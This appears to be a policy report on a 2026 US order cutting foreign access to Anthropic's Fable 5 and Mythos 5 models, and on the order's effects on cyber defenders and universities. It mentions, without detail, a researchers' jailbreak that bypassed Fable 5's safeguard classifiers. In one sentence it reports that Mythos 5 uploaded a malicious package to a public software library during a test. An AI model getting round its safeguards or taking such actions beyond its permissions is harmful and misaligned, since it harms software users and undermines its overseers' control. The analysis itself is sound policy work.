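Anthropic first replied, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported better evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write that code too, including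 its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The company ran these tests on its own product. But Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. The government has published nothing to contradict the test results.

The order is hardest to justify for Mythos 5. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, which anyone could use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic had given it only to vetted partners. Yet vetted foreign defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 and waited longest to get it back. If the government feared foreign access to the underlying model regardless of its safeguards, it may have wanted that result, but in that case the Amazon report prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

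The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis, but says nobody had used that ground to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

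Commerce also treated logging in to a model as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing opinions on remote computing. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government had not published the order or explained why it singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected the government of holding a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February during a dispute over military uses of its models.

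### The experts' letter and the allied reaction

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it, including those of at least 26 current or former heads of security. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the signatories as senior American and allied experts. The signatories argued that the order took good tools from defenders while attackers could use similar ones, including Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American models.

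Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's claims contradicted each other. The letter calls Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are not uniquely good, defenders could have switched to GPT-5.5 for a few weeks and lost little. If they were much better than other models, the US government had more reason to worry about them.

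Stamos gave a partial answer in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He told Axios that Fable 5 could show how a particular flaw might be exploited, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automatic attacks. Defenders need the demonstration to see how to protect a system, but they don't need the complete attack. On this view, Fable 5 could be a better defensive tool than its rivals without being a much better weapon. This is a reasonable argument for restoring Fable 5 but a weak one for restoring Mythos 5. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos, because Anthropic had not let them into Glasswing.

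European politicians cared more about who had made the decision than about what Fable 5 could do. Sobhan reports that some members of the European Parliament called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own AI. The German Marshall Fund thinks trust between American and European security specialists survived, thanks to years of joint operations, and wants a standing transatlantic forum to settle such disputes. Chatham House worries more about countries outside the alliance. It expects the "trusted partners" access scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries inside the scheme and those outside.

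Some of the European response came before the order. The French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral were already developing an alternative to Mythos in May, when the obstacle to access was Anthropic's choice of partners.

### How much of the harm came from the order

ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and that UK AISI didn't either, according to an insider. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, ENISA had waited 156 days:

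| Period in 2026 | Days | Obstacle to ENISA's access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 29 May | 52 | Anthropic had not offered it |
| 29 May to 12 June | 14 | Terms and security arrangements |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | The US order |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | No export control, but still no agreed terms |

The order was in force for 12% of that time but may have caused more of the delay, since Anthropic was still consulting Washington about foreign partners after 30 June. If Washington caused all of the delay in the last period, its share rises to 58%. Nobody has published the correspondence that would show how much of that delay it caused.

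OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. American law was the same for both companies by then, so most of the difference probably came from Anthropic's caution and the terms each side wanted.

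ENISA's wait for access to Mythos 5 used up much of its head start. Anthropic's first partners had the model for about five months, and ENISA for about two, before anyone could download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

No government, company or researcher appears to have published a measurement of how withholding models affected cyber defence, such as a count of late fixes or of break-ins that earlier access would have prevented. The German Marshall Fund says the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread. That suggests AI tools help, but the drop came before Mythos, so it can't show how losing access to Mythos affected defence.

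According to Anthropic's own figures, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly eight weeks, or about 25 per partner per week. A software company that found flaws at that rate but had the staff to check and repair only 10 a week would have a backlog of 150 after ten weeks. If it then lost the model for 18 days, its engineers would keep repairing flaws from the backlog, and few repairs would be delayed unless the model would have found something more urgent.

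A company that never had the model has no such list. If it could also have repaired 10 flaws a week, five months without access leaves more than 200 that it might have fixed. Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck, which fits the example. A short interruption therefore does much less harm than a long exclusion. The June order mostly just interrupted access for the American partners, but it prolonged the exclusion of foreign organisations that were about to join.

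Both figures probably overstate the loss, because other models can find many of the same flaws. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models. A Commission official, Despina Spanou, added that Europe should not neglect the basics while it waited for new models. Some EU countries had still not put the bloc's main cybersecurity directive into national law.

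The order left Fable 5 a little less useful to defenders even after it was lifted. To get it lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Staged access, vetted users and open release

Everyone in this dispute wants defenders to have good tools before attackers do. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an industry letter from August 2026, said there was only "a limited window" to strengthen defences. Wider access to models helps more defenders prepare in that time, but it also gives thieves and dishonest insiders more chances to steal or misuse them.

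Suppose each organisation with access has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting it fall into the wrong hands. The chance of at least one leak among *n* independent organisations is

$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

The chance of a leak is about 5% if 50 organisations have access and 18% if 200 do. With 100,000, a leak is practically certain. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools.

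A leak need not be a disaster, though. A stolen password gives access to the model only until the developer notices, unlike stolen weights, which the thief can keep for good. Glasswing members use Mythos through Anthropic's own service or a large cloud company's, so adding members mostly increases the risk of stolen passwords.

| Way of releasing a model | Example | Who can defend with it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
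|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations at first, then about 200 | Yes |
| Vetted users, for specific tasks | Anthropic's planned verification programme | Many more organisations | Yes, one user at a time |
| General release with safeguards | Fable 5 | Anyone, but filters block much security work | Yes |
| Open weights | Kimi K3 | Anyone | No |

Staged access suits the first months, when repairing the most widely used software is the priority. Willison (2026), an independent developer writing on the day of the launch, accepts in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the industry needed time to prepare. Staged access works badly for software that only one country uses, because a list of 200 organisations will never reach most of it.

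General release gives everyone access to a model but relies on filters to prevent misuse. Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, block requests that look dangerous and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. In its defence, Anthropic argued in June that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters only for requests within this margin. A wide margin makes a jailbreak less dangerous but makes the model less useful for honest security work, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

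Vetting can avoid this problem, because a hospital's security team can prove its identity and then use a model with fewer filters. That seems the best compromise for a model like Mythos, provided the vetting covers what an organisation does and how well it protects its passwords. The June order based access only on citizenship, which would admit an American criminal and exclude NATO's Belgian staff. Vetting users also does not control what the model itself does. The Next Web reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a misconfigured test.

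Governments also need a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would ask:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question. A shared scale might have prevented the June order, or at least made officials say where they disagreed.

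### Washington's continuing influence over releases

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that it directed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without a law authorising it.

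OpenAI gave the framework an early trial on 26 June when, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

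The delay was 12 days, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. But the government had just shut down a competitor's best model, and an official had told Axios that anything as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its release. The government has good reasons to test such models early, and Anthropic itself wants it to have the power to block unsafe ones, provided it does so under a published law with fair procedures.

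No procedure has been published yet. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not release the document, the tests or the starting date. In October the White House announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a further voluntary document with leading AI companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

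For other countries, the most important open question is whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) could not tell when writing *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. The framework evidently doesn't forbid all sharing after release, since ENISA got GPT-6 Astra a month after the White House finished it. But it may restrict sharing before release. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer may still invite AISI to do such testing during the American government's 30 days.

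## What the controls do to universities and research institutes

The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including the many who study and teach at American universities. This was unusual because US export law normally does not restrict university research that the researchers intend to publish. Most of the measured harm to universities seems to have other causes, such as lack of money for chips, visa refusals and investigations of scientists with Chinese ties.

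### What the law leaves alone

The export regulations do not cover software or unclassified technical information that is available to anyone, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Under BIS's *Part 734*, material posted on a public website qualifies if readers may pass it on. Sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author in the hope of publishing it is also exempt. Ordinary teaching in a course listed in the university's catalogue is exempt too, even if the course deals with controlled items, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*.

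Unpublished results also fall outside the controls if they come from "fundamental research", which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have not agreed to any secrecy for commercial or security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a large part of academic research qualifies.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology used to produce them. If a chip designer lends a professor its confidential plans, the plans stay controlled even if she publishes everything she learns from them. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by accepting certain conditions. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, warns that the exclusion does not apply if a sponsor must approve publication or if the project limits who may join based on citizenship. Losing it does not automatically create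 a licence requirement, since many items under the regulations need no licence for most countries, but somebody then has to check whether one is needed.

Published model weights are not subject to the controls, for the same reason as published papers. The Diffusion Rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Restricting those models would achieve little, because a better one is already available to download.

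### A student with two models

Suppose an Indian doctoral student without US permanent residence works in a laboratory in Ohio. She wants to know how well AI models find software flaws, and starts with Qwen. She downloads its weights, retrains the model on the university's H100s and writes a paper. She needs no export licence for any of this, and a Chinese student wouldn't either.

Next she wants to compare Qwen with a closed model. This is normally allowed, because she receives the model's answers and not its weights or source code. But if BIS sends the developer a letter like the one in June, she loses access. Her plan to publish doesn't exempt her, because she only uses the model as a research tool. She must wait for a licence or choose another model, unless a court decides that Commerce can't treat access to a model as an export. She could also break the rule by accident. Greenberg Traurig's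 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction can extend to internal tools that automatically pass a foreign employee's requests to the model.

The student's American professor could run the tests for her if the developer kept the model open to Americans, which Anthropic could not do in June. But if the laboratory formally agrees to keep foreigners off that part of the project, it has accepted a citizenship restriction and may lose the exclusion for the results. The student might then have to wait for a compliance officer before reading her own group's data.

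### Restricted institutions

BIS's Entity List limits what exporters may send to some Chinese universities, but researchers there can still read published papers and download published model weights. Some of these universities have also bought restricted Nvidia chips, according to procurement records.

The Pentagon's Section 1286 list includes 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Since the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them. Earlier versions mostly listed universities involved in military technology, according to T-invariant, a science news site. The list now includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities (The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*). An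 American professor can still lawfully write a paper with a colleague at Fudan, but not on a Pentagon grant. Export law's exclusion for fundamental research doesn't help, because the funding ban covers that same research.

### Chips for academics

Academics had few advanced chips even where they needed no licence to get them. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 2,000 years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model.

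Australian universities could import any AI chip without an American licence in 2024. They still relied mainly on the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Cost probably explains both the age and the number of their chips.

The best comparison between countries comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. It measures each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs reported by the chip's peak speed. By this measure, 30.4% of papers involving China ranked in the top fifth for their year, a higher share than for any other country. The shares for Canada, the United States,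 Japan and the United Arab Emirates were also above 20%, while those for Israel, Spain and Switzerland were below 20%.

Chinese researchers do not look short of chips by this measure, but it is a poor test of the controls. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. The sample includes papers from both before and after October 2022, and it includes companies' papers, which reported 85% more computing power than others after adjusting for year, conference and topic. Comparing Chinese universities' papers from before and after that date, without companies' papers, would be much more informative.

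A shortage of chips also seems to reduce researchers' citations less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. This figure probably understates the harm, because researchers with four GPUs choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, and the experiments they never attempt produce no papers to count.

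There seems to be no comparable count for universities in Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where new chips have needed a licence only since November 2026. National computing programmes may help some of these universities. The remote-access rule is unlikely to matter much to Chinese universities at first. Its threshold would allow about 190 researchers to use four H100s each, and Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying to "companies", so it isn't clear whether it covers universities.

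### Joint papers with China

American and Chinese scientists work together less than they used to, but the decline began before the chip controls. Their joint research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025). China's joint papers with other countries fell sharply in 2021, and those with the United States fell most. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) lists several likely reasons, including the pandemic, FBI investigations and a 90% cut in visas for Chinese students.

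*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) examines seven Chinese universities with close military ties, all on the Entity List. Across more than 250,000 papers, their collaboration with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while their collaboration with other countries kept growing. This suggests a problem specific to the United States, but the study doesn't show that the Entity List caused the decline because it has no comparison group of unlisted universities.

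Lu and Xiao also say BIS listed two universities in Harbin in May 2019, but it did so in mid-2020. BIS had listed two of the others, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, in 2001. Joint papers grew for more than a decade while those two were on the list, so being listed can't be the whole explanation.

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with a foreign co-author fell most in less sensitive fields, the reverse of what one would expect if security policy were driving the decline. Between 2018 and 2022 the share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. It fell largely because China published so much more on its own. Her totals imply that the number of papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. These figures cover partners from every country, so they could hide a fall in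 work with Americans.

Wagner also compared the titles and abstracts of several thousand computer science papers. Security-sensitive words became less common in papers with Chinese authors but more common in the field as a whole. Her preliminary interpretation is that researchers kept collaborating but described their work more cautiously. If she is right, the controls have made sensitive research harder to spot but have not stopped it.

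The best-designed study is about the US National Institutes of Health's investigations of scientists' foreign ties, which began in 2018, not about export controls. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares 35,140 American scientists who had past collaborators in China with 78,086 who had past collaborators in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published less relative to the others. Mistrust can evidently reduce research in the United States too, at least in medicine and biology.

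The controls may also drive scientists away. Education Roadmap's *Study Shows Drastic Decline In US-China Scientific Exchange* reports that Chinese scientists became less likely to stay in the United States after a doctorate. The probability fell by 3.6 percentage points, or 4% of the average, which implies a drop from about 90% to 86%.

Nobody appears to have done a similar comparison of listed and unlisted Chinese universities, or of AI laboratories before and after the chip controls. It is plausible that the controls have damaged academic AI research in China, but nobody has measured the damage yet.

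### The precedent of intrusion software

Security researchers had a similar dispute over export controls a decade ago. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on controlling exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that after the Arab Spring, activists showed that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 the members agreed to control "intrusion software".

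The drafters tried to spare researchers by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled and restricting the tools for making, delivering and operating it, along with the technology for developing it. Critics in Just Security replied that this drew no clear line, because security auditors and spies use much the same tools. To prove that a software flaw is real, a researcher usually writes a small program that exploits it. Explaining that program to the software's maker could count as exporting the controlled technology.

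Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes the "deluge" of comments after BIS proposed an American version of the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software in May 2015. Researchers often report flaws to a general email address, so they can't know whether a foreign employee will read the message. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that a company might also need a licence to warn its own foreign offices about an attack. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* reports that more than a hundred members of Congress objected, and the government returned to renegotiate the controls. Rights groups led by the EFF (2015) still wanted to control surveillance tools, but with narrower wording.

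In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted disclosing security flaws and responding to attacks, including dismantling networks of hijacked computers (Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*). BIS published a new American rule in October 2021, with a broad exception for security work, and it took effect in March 2022. The 2015 American draft was badly worded and could have restricted defenders, but it never took effect, so there is no evidence of how much harm it would have done.

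The main objection also applies to AI models, since they too serve both defenders and attackers, but the remedy suits them less well. The 2017 exemption protects a researcher who tells a company about a flaw, whereas an order like the one in June takes away the tool for finding flaws. An exemption from such an order would have to cover defensive use of the model, which a developer can't easily tell from an attack. However, a developer can approve or remove individual users of a closed model, which nobody can do with exploit code after emailing it.

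Researchers defeated the 2015 proposal because BIS published it and asked for comments. An is-informed letter gives them no chance to comment, and Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader public rules.

### The security reply

People who work for a hostile government can also join an open laboratory. Visiting scientists learn practical details that never appear in papers, and the research exclusion doesn't depend on whom they will work for at home or on how dangerous the research is. A university that trained a model exceptionally good at hacking could put it outside the export regulations by posting the weights online, unless the government had classified them.

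The concern about particular universities has some basis. Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions risks, found that the three civilian universities newly added to the Pentagon's list all had connections to China's military modernisation, in fields from hypersonic weapons to advanced semiconductors. But a connection doesn't prove that any American research reached a weapon, and a large university is likely to have some military connections, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does through the laboratory it runs for the Pentagon.

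The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* recommends protecting specific technologies and keeping other channels open, partly because joint work lets Americans see what China can do. This is the better policy for AI because American researchers have a lot to learn from the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. It would still make sense to keep a missile laboratory's staff away from confidential chip designs.

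### Why firms cope better

A company that keeps its best technology secret can't rely on the research exclusions, so it needs export lawyers anyway. The lawyers can apply for licences and keep some employees off some projects, and the company can spread the cost over its sales. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to work out which users, departments and countries can reach a restricted model, directly or through other software. This is tedious for a company and much harder for a university, where hundreds of small research groups choose their own tools and their members change every term.

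Universities avoid most export-control compliance work by publishing their research. But frontier AI research increasingly depends on closed models and unpublished methods, and companies attach conditions to both. A research group that accepts a company's secrecy terms gets closer to the frontier, but it may lose the exclusion for published research that let it hire people of any nationality.

Nvidia can replace many of the foreign customers it loses to export controls, while a university could lose good students and colleagues. A doctoral student who has to abandon a project halfway may lose a year of a five-year degree.
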